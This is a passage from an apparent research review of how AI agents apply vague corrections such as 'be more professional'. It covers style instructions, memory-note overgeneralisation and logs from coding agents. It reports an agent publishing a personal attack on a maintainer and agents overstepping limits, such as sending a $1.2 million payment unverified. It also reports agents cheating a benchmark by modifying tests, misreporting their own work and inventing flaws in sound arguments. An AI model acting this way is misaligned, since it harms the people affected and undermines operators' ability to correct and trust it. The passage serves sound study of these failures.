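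GPT-4 was a reasonable judge. On 200 examples, it agreed with the majority of three people 84% of the time, compared with 91% for an individual annotator.

### "Professional" among the phrases

"Professional" was one of the 132 phrases the researchers used for writing new text, but not one of the 210 they used for editing. "Formal" was on both lists. The published results don't show either word causing a side effect, but this is only mildly reassuring because they include at most about 30 pairs per experiment.

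"Professional" appears as an inadequate update. The annotators agreed that professional text should be terser, but asking for more professional text made it terser in only 44% of cases for Llama and 42% for Mistral. With 100 prompts, neither figure is clearly different from 50%, so the word had no reliable effect on terseness. An operator who writes "be more professional" because an agent's comments are too long might well see no improvement.

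People were also unsure what "professional" meant. Jones and colleagues asked applicants for annotation work whether making text more professional should make it more disrespectful. One successful applicant said no, since professionalism is supposed to increase respect. But they couldn't say whether turning a direct criticism into a cautious suggestion would be more professional, because the softer wording might make the matter seem less urgent.

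### Newer models told to be professional

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are small and now old. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These are still smaller, cheaper models, much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

The researchers studied 13 style words that are common in chatbot research. For "professional", each model answered a single message twice, once with no style instruction and once with "Please be professional in your response" in its system prompt. The researchers kept the two replies to about the same length. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then chose the more professional one. If the instruction had no effect, it would choose the styled reply half the time.

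When users wanted practical help, the styled reply won only 57% of the time for GPT-5-mini and at most 71% for the other four models with published figures. This effect is weak, given that the instruction named the quality being judged. The ordinary replies were probably professional already, so there was little to change. An agent whose persona file encourages swearing would have more room to improve.

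In those other four models, the instruction also made replies less friendly. The researchers tried to fix this by asking for replies that were "professional but friendly". The table shows how often each styled reply beat the plain one.

| Model | "Professional": more professional | "Professional": friendlier | "Professional but friendly": more professional | "Professional but friendly": friendlier |
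|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60% | 47% | 52% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 40% | 49% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71% | 37% | 51% | 77% |

In three of the four models, adding "but friendly" removed most or all of the gain in professionalism. The loss of friendliness was small in GPT-OSS-20B and Llama, and Llama's wasn't significant under a stricter statistical test.

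Conversely, telling a model to be "friendly" in casual conversation made it less professional in six of the eight models. In those six, the plain reply beat the friendly one on professionalism 64% to 91% of the time. Cho and colleagues examined one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, and found that in 62% of cases the friendly reply contained exclamation marks and the plain one didn't. This was true of 67% of the friendly replies that lost on professionalism and 29% of those that didn't. The friendly replies also used more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", and more often offered further help or asked a follow-up question.

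This suggests that these models treat "professional" largely as an instruction about register, or level of formality. However, the evidence comes from one model's judgment of another's writing. A second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the first on 76% of individual comparisons, and no people checked the results. The models also wrote only one reply each and had no tools, so they could show professionalism only in their prose.

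The same word can affect models differently. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how 100 common adjectives changed five models' scores on a multiple-choice exam. "Academic" was among the most helpful words for OpenAI's o3 and among the most harmful for its GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, the effect reversed when the instruction came after the question instead of before it. The adjectives that most affected one company's models were almost unrelated to those that most affected another's. These findings are tentative because the average effect of "academic" on GPT-4o-mini was less than one percentage point either way and the exam had only 285 questions. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so the same correction may have had different effects from one day to the next.

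### Rewriting text to be more professional

People often ask models to make an existing text more professional, which is closer to what an agent does when it revises a comment. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) gave five models the instruction "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct", along with emails, social media posts and news articles in several varieties of English. They tracked 108 expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English.

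When asked for professionalism, the models turned "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" into "Please complete the task & respond promptly", and "Respected sir" into "Hello". They removed 37% of the regional vocabulary, 56% of the regional grammar and 72% of the expressions the writers used to convey politeness or social position. An Indian office worker might reasonably consider "Hello" less professional than "Respected sir".

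The word "professional" explains only part of this loss. When the researchers asked for better "clarity & grammar" instead, the average loss per text fell from 11.6% to 9.3%. Asking the models to keep the writer's cultural voice reduced it to 8.2%. Most of the loss therefore occurred regardless of the instruction.

These averages are hard to reconcile with the other figures, which add up to a loss of 53% of all tracked expressions. The averages may include texts that contained no tracked expressions to begin with. The researchers say they excluded such texts, but they found only 624 expressions in 1,490 texts, so most texts can't have contained any. The study also used only small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no speakers of these varieties judged the results.

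Models favour standard English even when nobody asks for it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces this to post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, OLMo-2-7B matched a user's informal style at a rate of 0.41 before post-training and 0.009 after training on preferred answers. It rarely reproduced features of African American English before post-training, and almost never did afterwards. Five deployed chatbots also hardly ever answered in African American English, although they often replied to Nigerian Pidgin in kind. Telling a model to be "more professional" therefore pushes it further towards standard English, which it already favours, and this mainly disadvantages people who ordinarily use other kinds of English.

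Rewriting also changes how forcefully a text makes its point. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares workplace emails written by people with models' rewrites of them. In one, a manager enforcing a return to the office wrote "Unfortunately, we are a very rigid company". Claude 3.5 Haiku's version opened by congratulating the employee on a newborn son and introduced the policy as "upcoming workplace changes". The rewrite is kinder and more formal, but an employee could read that opening without realising how rigid the company was. In personal stories, *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models spelled out contractions, used "I" less and described events in a more detached way. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice only partly prevented this.

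The rewrite may even reverse the argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments, to compare the students' own revisions with those of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the student's conclusion, so the reason now contradicted it.

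That is a single example, but the models' revisions moved further from the original meaning than the students' did, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. The researchers measured this by converting each essay into a vector that roughly represents its meaning. The expert's comments may have encouraged some of the larger changes, since many of the comments concerned content. *CLEAR* (2025) found that models shortened arguments by 5% to 37% on average when rewriting them, which could also remove content.

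None of these last four studies tested the word "professional", but together with the study of regional English, they suggest that operators should expect a style correction to affect substance too. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to find bugs. If "be more professional" made its reports gentler as well as more polite, a warning that some code gives wrong answers might become a remark that the code could benefit from review.

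### Detecting what someone wants without acting on it

A model can change the wrong things in response to a word, but it can also fail to use information it carries about what someone wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this second problem by examining the numbers inside models as they processed a message.

In each message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or a critical evaluation. The opening shows which, for example "I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt", and the rest of the message is identical. Kwon wrote eight versions of each kind of opening and combined them with 60 objects.

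Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal activity, using the activity just before the model began its reply. To make sure the probe hadn't just memorised particular words, Kwon trained it on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth. It identified what the sender wanted almost perfectly in all six models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. A classifier given only the words of the message did no better than guessing.

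The probe also did well when the sender only implied the wish. "It's a birthday present for my mom" suggests the sender wants appreciation, while "it's going in my portfolio" suggests scrutiny. The probe told such cases apart 87% to 95% of the time, although here the words alone were enough to do so 65% of the time.

The replies were less reliable. Kwon counted a wish for recognition as honoured if the reply acknowledged the work without unrequested criticism or help. Kwon then tried to push the replies towards recognition by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it writes.

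| Model | Honours the wish by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models had a clear gap between what the probe could read and what the model did. In the other three, the gain from steering was small enough to be due to chance. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, honoured the wish 78% of the time without steering.

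Kwon checked the result against 48 random vectors of the same strength, none of which changed behaviour as much as the real vector did in the two models tested. Three people, including Kwon, also rated 60 replies without knowing which ones had been steered, and their ratings agreed well with each other and with the automatic scoring. Kwon reports that a probe could also detect whether senders wanted sympathy or practical help with a problem, but steering for this did no better than random vectors.

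The findings support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model has understood anything or would normally use that information. Steering is better evidence, but it was crude. In the two smaller Qwen models, it also reduced explicitly requested criticism from about 80% of replies to about 10%. Kwon argues that the vector represents the sender's wish and doesn't just turn feedback off, because it points in a different direction from a vector fitted to the replies alone. But a model that withholds requested feedback isn't following the sender's wishes more closely. Kwon is also an independent researcher who worked alone, wrote the messages, and studied models far smaller than the best now available.

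Kwon also added instructions to the system prompt of Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model. Stating explicitly what the sender wanted raised the rate at which the model honoured that wish from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%, apparently because the model took it as encouragement to help more. With 60 messages, the drop could partly be chance, but the explicit instruction clearly worked better. Like many corrections, the vague instruction called for attention without specifying what to do differently.

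### How a correction can stop at the wording

Suppose an agent writes, "He closed my pull request because he's scared a bot will show him up," and its operator says, "You should act more professional." The agent revises the comment to read, "The decision to close this contribution appears to reflect discomfort with AI contributors rather than an assessment of its technical merit." The example is invented, but the changes are typical of those researchers have observed. The revision drops the contraction, uses a cooler tone and refers to "the decision" instead of the maintainer. Most judges would call it more professional, even though it makes the same accusation.

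The agent could produce that revision even if it understood that the operator wanted it to stop attacking people. Kwon's results show that information about a person's wishes can be present in a model without determining its reply. If the model most strongly tends to respond to "professional" by writing more formally, it may do that instead of what the operator wanted.

A style instruction affects the text a model is about to write, so it wouldn't change a post the agent has already published. To withdraw that post, the agent would have to treat "be more professional" as a reason to open a file or run a command. None of these studies gave a model that option, so they can't show how often an agent would take it. They do suggest why an operator might wrongly believe the agent had withdrawn the post. The agent's next comment would be polite, which is the most visible thing the operator asked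 for, so the operator would have little reason to check whether the attack was still online.

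## How far and how long a correction is applied

An agent can understand what its operator meant by "you should act more professional" and still get the scope wrong in two ways. It may forget the correction and attack the next maintainer who rejects its code. Or it may apply the correction to situations the operator didn't mean it to cover, for example by no longer telling maintainers when their code is wrong. Researchers call this second error overgeneralisation.

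How long a correction lasts depends partly on where the system keeps it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to improve agents with written feedback, points out that identical feedback can have very different effects. Feedback in the model's context, the text it is currently working from, affects a single episode. Feedback saved in a memory file can carry over into later sessions. Training on the feedback changes the model itself, and so affects everything the model does afterwards. An operator who types a five-word reply probably hasn't thought about which of these they want.

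### Forgetting a correction

An agent can lose a correction before the session is over. When a long session nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software summarises the earlier conversation and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. The summary could easily leave out a correction the operator made once, in passing. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of 4,265 coding sessions, and an average of 3.7 in the sessions that had any. About six in seven occurred while the agent was working through its own steps rather than responding to a new user message. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes users' complaints that an agent seems to change after compaction, even though it can still have its plan, instructions and files.

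Agents also disobey corrections that are in their context. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied one person's coding sessions over about two months and found 142 cases where an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, removed the person's preference from each task description, and varied how they gave it to six models.

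| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in ordinary language | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, in ordinary language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

A typical correction told the agent to clean up its debug files before stopping. Agents sometimes repeated a rule like this in their plans and then broke it. Picking out the relevant rules for them didn't help, so their main difficulty wasn't finding the right rule in a long list. Explicit conditions and checks did help. But these were one person's preferences, and a program can detect leftover files much more easily than unprofessional conduct.

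### Training on one sentence of feedback

Early research on overgeneralisation used feedback with a clearly stated scope. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, collected 100 sentences of feedback, half of them written by GPT-4. One example they gave GPT-4 to imitate was "When emailing Jared, use a formal and professional tone". A model that learned this properly would use that tone with Jared and write to everyone else as before.

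The researchers tested Mistral 7B. Putting the feedback in its prompt changed its answers to requests the feedback didn't cover, even though the prompt told it to apply the feedback only where relevant. Fine-tuning the model on the feedback had similar side effects. Their own method, C3PO, reduced them in four steps:

1. **Find where the feedback applies.** GPT-4 lists categories of relevant requests and writes examples. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, one example asks for a basic queue in Python.

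2. **Find where it doesn't.** GPT-4 also writes near misses, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.

3. **Collect answers.** The model answers every request as it normally would. Where the feedback applies, it also writes a revised answer that follows it.

4. **Train on both.** The model learns to prefer the revised answers where the feedback applies and to keep its original answers elsewhere.

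The training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_DPO(relevant) + λ1 × L_SFT(unrelated) + λ2 × L_SFT(near misses)

The direct preference optimisation (DPO) term falls as the model comes to favour the revised answers over the originals. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) terms fall as the model becomes more likely to reproduce its original answers. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how strongly the training protects the old behaviour. Raising λ2 above 0.1 made the model much worse at following the feedback where it applied, and only slightly reduced overgeneralisation.

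In the results below, a score of 1 in the middle column means the model followed the feedback much better than before, and a score of 0 in the last column means there was no unwanted change.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
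| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Preference training without the two protective terms | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO offered the best trade-off, but it had an advantage over an agent given a vague correction, because the sentence about Jared specifies its own scope. If the feedback were only "be more professional", GPT-4 would have to guess the scope in the first step, and the training would then build that guess into the model.

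### The scope of a note

Agents now commonly store corrections in memory notes, which don't require any training. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether agents apply their own notes too widely. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and distinguished three sets of situations:

- **sc(H), the scope of the history:** the situations in which the lesson of the original conversation, H, is warranted.
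- **sc(m), the scope of the note:** the situations that the note, m, covers as written.
- **sc_π(m), the scope of use:** the situations in which the agent, π, actually acts on the note.

An agent makes a writing error when sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). It makes a reading error when it acts on the note in a situation that neither sc(m) nor sc(H) includes.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a scratch file without checking first, and the agent later makes a payment without asking. If the agent had written "do not ask for confirmation", it was following a note that was too broad. If it had written "the user told me not to check before deleting this scratch file", the note was good and the agent misapplied it.

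Dropping the condition from a note can cause many mistakes by itself. Suppose an agent follows its notes exactly, and five of its next 100 tasks are scratch-file deletions while the other 95 require confirmation. Dropping the condition would raise its mistakes from zero to 95.

Some agents in the study received the raw transcript of the conversation instead of a note. A transcript by definition has the same scope as the history, so an agent that overgeneralises from it has misread it.

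These definitions assume that sc(H) has a definite boundary. It may not have one for "you should act more professional," because the operator may never have considered whether the remark covered private messages. The experiments largely avoid this problem by testing the agents on tasks far from the original conversation.

### From scratch files to payment runs

In the main experiment, each model did trivial coding chores, such as deleting a TODO file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with a remark like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, it received the note and one of 300 simulated tasks. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9.

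In 200 of the later tasks, looking into the request revealed a reason to consult the user. In the other 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have revealed a problem. Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the agent went ahead without asking or checking. The agents also had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials with that note and in none of the ten trials without it.

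Some of this came from how the notes were written. Another judge model rated 599 notes and the original instructions on a five-level scale of how much they allowed the agent to do. The lowest level allowed a single action, once. The highest let the agent act at its own discretion, even when it couldn't undo a step that affected other people. The judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by two levels on average.

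But narrower notes were only slightly safer, with those in the lower three levels leading to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those at the top. Raw transcripts also raised these two models' rates of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%. When the agent had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, transcripts did about as much harm as notes. So an operator who finds an agent's notes reasonable can't assume that the agent will apply them reasonably.

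In a variant of the experiment, the user said "you should prioritize speed here" instead of telling the agent to stop asking. This remark is closer to "you should act more professional", because it names a general quality rather than a particular act. The word "here" limited the remark to the current task, but only 32 of 575 notes kept that limit. The agents treated a preference about one task as a reason to skip safety checks the user hadn't mentioned, and the notes raised the rate of unsafe actions to 51–72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 13–28% for Opus 4.7.

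MJ Rathbun's operator discouraged questions in words much like those used in the main experiment, and the agent may also have saved them as a standing rule.

### Users who wanted stricter feedback

Another experiment comes closest to testing a correction of tone. In ten messages, users described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by overly lenient feedback, and complained that they had been reassured when they needed correcting. The models wrote notes about these users and later reviewed 40 sound arguments that users presented as their own.

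Without a memory note, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With one, the figure was about 60% for Opus 4.7, 65% for Sonnet 5, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. When given notes based on a student's request for strict grading, Opus 4.7 accused a sensible business plan of attacking a straw man, though without memory it had praised the same passage for rejecting a false choice.

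The notes also lowered the marks that all five Claude models gave to correct mathematical proofs. When Opus 4.7 compared the user's poem with a worse one, the share of cases in which it preferred the user's fell from 55% to 24%.

Notes about users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. After reading them, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of incorrect math solutions, up from 22%, and all five models more often preferred the user's poem when it was weaker.

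Scope explains only part of this. At least one user had asked for blunt criticism of their arguments, so a strict review of a later argument was arguably what they wanted. But the model invented errors when they wanted it to catch real ones. The models seem to have misunderstood the new standard as well as its scope, taking "stricter" to mean "more critical". An agent could make the same mistake with "more professional" by becoming more deferential when the operator only wanted it to stop attacking people.

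### How much the models differed

The table shows how often each Claude model acted unsafely on the 200 tasks where it should have consulted the user, averaged over everyday and coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

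Fable 5 looks nearly unaffected here, but it also faulted 54% of sound arguments. Opus 4.8 did fairly well on these tasks too, but badly elsewhere. After ten sessions in which it correctly updated outdated software tests, its notes raised its rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%. The benchmark's tests contradict the specification, so the honest course is to leave them failing. In one run, Sonnet 5 cited its notes and dismissed as boilerplate an explicit instruction not to modify the tests. An agent can therefore follow a stored lesson even when it conflicts with an instruction in the current task.

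GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15% of its notes about permission stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. The notes still made GPT-5.6 behave less safely.

Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke overgeneralisation, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The software also loaded each note automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have to find it among many others.

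### Attempts to limit what a memory affects

*The Memory Trap* proposes several remedies but doesn't test them. An agent could record who gave each permission, for what task, and on what occasion. The software around the agent could require the user's approval before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Developers could train models to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of instructions when the stakes are high.

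The researchers tested whether other information in the memory file would weaken the effect. When the file already contained a long profile of the user's unrelated interests, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, because fewer of its new notes stated standing rules. The standing rules it did write were as harmful as before, and three other Claude models showed no consistent improvement.

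Simpler fixes have had small effects in chat assistants. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped stored memories by area of life instead of presenting them as one list. This reduced the influence of memories on unrelated areas by an average of 8.8% across seven models. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested fixes that developers can add to existing memory systems and found that they helped to a limited extent and often reduced useful personalisation. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) narrowed the scope of harmful lessons after an agent had written them, which repaired some of the lessons while keeping their useful content.

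### Rules with checks

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce to turn corrections into rules that software can check. When a user sends a message, the system first checks whether it contains a lasting correction. "Be detailed this time" applies only to the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored rule. The system then records the required behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions, and must support each with the user's words.

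The system then tries to write a check. Suppose a user asks the agent to keep comments that explain why the code contains a workaround, but only in a certain project. The check compares the file before and after an edit. It passes if the explanation survives in any wording and fails if the workaround remains without it. It doesn't apply to other projects, and it returns "unknown" if the original comment is missing. Before the system uses a check, a separate model call labels test cases without seeing the expected answers, and the check must give the right result on all of them.

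During later tasks, the software can block an action, comment on a file or send a reply back for revision. Current instructions take precedence over stored rules. If a rule is clear but too hard to check, the agent sees it only as guidance.

In tests of TellOnce with three models, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase and then said nothing more. On ClawArena, a set of multi-step tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 35% of rounds with TellOnce and 74% with PGMem, the best rival system. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 88% to 69%. On travel-planning tasks, all three models had violation rates between 12% and 15%. Their success at the tasks stayed about the same.

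These results show that TellOnce reduces forgetting. They provide little evidence about overgeneralisation, because the researchers counted how often the system failed to follow a preference that applied, but not how often it followed one that didn't. A separate test of how the system selects rules gives some indication of overgeneralisation. With 47 stored rules, 85% of those it selected were relevant. With 497, that fell to 70%, and the system missed a fifth of the rules it needed.

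TellOnce would probably not store "you should act more professional", because it creates no lasting rule when it can't determine the behaviour or the scope, even after searching the session for context. That prevents the agent from overgeneralising, but only by discarding the correction, so the agent would treat the next maintainer who rejects its code no better.

### Sorting corrections by how long they last

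*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, sorts corrections into three classes. It doesn't store task-temporary corrections, though it may use them to remove an old memory that wrongly preserved a one-off request. It stores scenario-specific corrections with the conditions under which they apply. It stores long-term corrections as general facts, preferences or limits on behaviour.

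The evidence for this sorting is a single example. A user wanted company but found group plans tiring, and worried that friends would think her unreliable. The system stored her preference for flexible, low-pressure plans as a general one, but applied its advice about tactful wording only to messages explaining her plans to friends. It then correctly predicted which of two invitations she would accept, after getting this wrong before. The developers acknowledge that one case doesn't establish a general improvement.

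Zhou and colleagues gave TellOnce's sorting a better test. They wrote 192 instructions, some lasting, some temporary and some unclear about when they applied. The system stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones and none of the other 72. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 did the sorting, it failed to set aside six of the 24 unclear ones. The researchers also varied the wording to signal how long each instruction should last. That made the test easier than interpreting most vague corrections, including the remark to MJ Rathbun, which contained no such signal.

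A single correction may also belong to several classes at once. Withdrawing the attack, if the operator wanted that, is a one-off task. Not attacking maintainers who reject the agent's code is a rule for that situation. Not publishing accusations about anyone's motives may be a permanent limit. A system that has to put the whole correction in one class will lose some of these instructions or apply them for the wrong length of time.

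### A note for "be more professional"

A careless note might read, "The operator prefers professional communication. Avoid conflict with maintainers." An agent reading it in a later session wouldn't know that an attack was still online, and might keep quiet about a serious bug to avoid an argument.

The table shows an invented alternative that MJ Rathbun could have written. It follows Liang and colleagues' advice to record the occasion and who spoke.

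| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | The operator wrote, "you should act more professional." |
| Occasion | I had reported complaints about my matplotlib pull request. I had accused a maintainer there of prejudice and linked to my post attacking him. |
| Interpretation | Don't attack people's character or motives. This is my inference, and the operator hasn't confirmed it. |
| Where it applies | Public comments and posts about maintainers who review my code. It probably also covers other named people. |
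| What stays the same | Keep reporting bugs plainly and disagreeing about code. This gives me no new permission to delete things or skip checks. |
| Remedy | Unresolved. The post is still online, and the operator hasn't said whether to withdraw it. |
| Duration | Not stated. Keep this after the matplotlib dispute ends, and revise it if the operator says more. |

An agent that records the operator's words separately from its own interpretation can revise its guess later without losing the evidence. The entry on what stays the same helps keep the agent from applying the correction too broadly. The agent should also keep this note out of any persona file it is free to rewrite, because it could gradually edit the limit away.

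Even fairly narrow notes led to unsafe actions in *The Memory Trap*, so the operator would do well to add a check like those in TellOnce. The software could examine any draft about a named person before the agent publishes it. The check would block a claim that a maintainer rejected code out of insecurity, but allow an argument that he misread a speed test. It wouldn't apply to a bug report that names nobody. Because the agent has already published the original attack, the check wouldn't catch it, so the note has to list that post as still unresolved.

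## What logs of deployed coding agents show

In the tests described so far, researchers designed the situations and often the corrections too. Logs of real work show what people object to when they want something done. Two large studies of such logs are about programming, where the operator is a developer who asks an agent to change code, looks at the result and types a reply.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About 14,800 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The rest came from an early release of the collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The two studies therefore share some data and don't independently confirm each other.

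### Finding failures through complaints

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer then objected in the conversation. They found them in three steps:

1. **Extract.** GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of the third. It described each episode and quoted the messages that supported the description.

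2. **Filter.** The same model then checked each description against its quotations, and kept 16,118 of 29,896. About 39% of the rejected descriptions criticised the agent for something the developer had never objected to. Another 36% assumed that the agent had skipped a task because the log didn't show it doing the work.

3. **Label.** The model labelled each remaining episode by the form the failure took, its cause, the damage and whether anyone resolved it.

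Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and scored the extraction 1.77 out of 2 on average. The labels are less reliable. GPT-5.4 matched the label the experts agreed on 84% of the time for the form of the failure and 72% for its cause. Before discussing the cases, the experts had agreed on the cause in only 65% of them.

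The table shows the forms. They add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% |

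GPT-5.4 traced 44% of the misread requests to an instruction that left something important open. By that count, about 12% of all episodes began with an underspecified request that the agent filled in wrongly. In one episode, a developer asked "could we paginate?", the agent made the page load more items as the reader scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

In another episode, the developer asked why one slide was "showing landscape", and the agent changed the format of the slides to stop it. The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape and had only been asking for an explanation. The agent mistook a literal question for a request, whereas models in the laboratory comprehension tests mostly erred by taking indirect requests literally.

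Broken constraints were more common than misread requests, and GPT-5.4 labeled the cause of 74% of them as a failure to follow a clear instruction. It used this label when no more specific cause fit, so the label explains little, but it suggests that many failures would have happened even if the developer had been perfectly clear. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent produced a full migration workflow.

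In most episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort and lost trust. In 1,372 episodes the agent damaged code or something else in the system, and only about 49 of those affected anything outside the developer's project and computer, such as a live service. A public post attacking a named person would be unusual in this collection.

A resolution is visible in the log for only 1,504 episodes (9.3%). In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The 91% is high partly because the study included an episode only if the developer had objected, which usually excludes cases where the agent noticed its own mistake first.

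The other 90.7% of episodes aren't necessarily failures, because developers tend to say when something is still broken and move on without comment when it works. For the same reason, the log gives only a minimum for how often agents recover after an objection: 1,376 of 16,118 episodes, or 8.5%.

### How often developers push back

By September 2026, SWE-chat had grown to almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 messages from developers. Baumann and colleagues measured pushback in the sessions that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% counting the times they interrupted the agent while it was working. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

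Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback. The examples below come from their instructions to the model that sorted the messages, and the last two columns apply the five unknowns to them.

| Kind | Example | What the agent learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "you changed the wrong file" | The fault, and sometimes the new standard | Often the remedy, such as whether to restore the wrong file |
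| Rejection | "undo that" | The remedy | The fault, and what to do instead |
| Failure report | "it's still crashing" | The symptom, and that it has to stop | The cause |

"You should act more professional" would probably count as a correction because it redirects the agent, but it gives the agent less information than any of the three examples. The agent can try to reproduce a crash, and "undo that" specifies an action.

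The 46% probably overstates how often the agent was at fault. Corrections include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The sorting model also had instructions to lean towards pushback when it was unsure and the message contained words like "wrong" or "I said". It correctly identified whether there was any pushback in 79 of 100 messages that people had labelled.

Using a stricter count, Tang and colleagues found a much lower figure, about one episode for every 20 developer messages, in command-line sessions that came mostly from the early release of SWE-chat. Their count is stricter because one episode can include several complaints, and because their filter removed anything the quotations didn't clearly support. The share of messages that are complaints ranges from one in 20 to nearly one in two, depending on what counts as a complaint.

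### The turn after a correction

Neither study measured how often an agent gets things right in the turn after a correction, repeats its mistake, or changes more than the developer wanted, or compared short corrections with specific ones. SWE-chat contains the exchanges needed to study these questions, but so far the published results on them are only individual cases.

In one of these, an agent repeatedly changed the wrong parameter of an animation despite the developer's corrections. A model rated the session's success at 10 out of 100. According to Baumann and colleagues, the agent never checked its assumptions before editing. It evidently accepted that the animation was wrong but kept misunderstanding which setting controlled it. This failure may not be typical even of bad sessions. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions, the most common problems were interruptions that ended the session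 early and work unrelated to the request.

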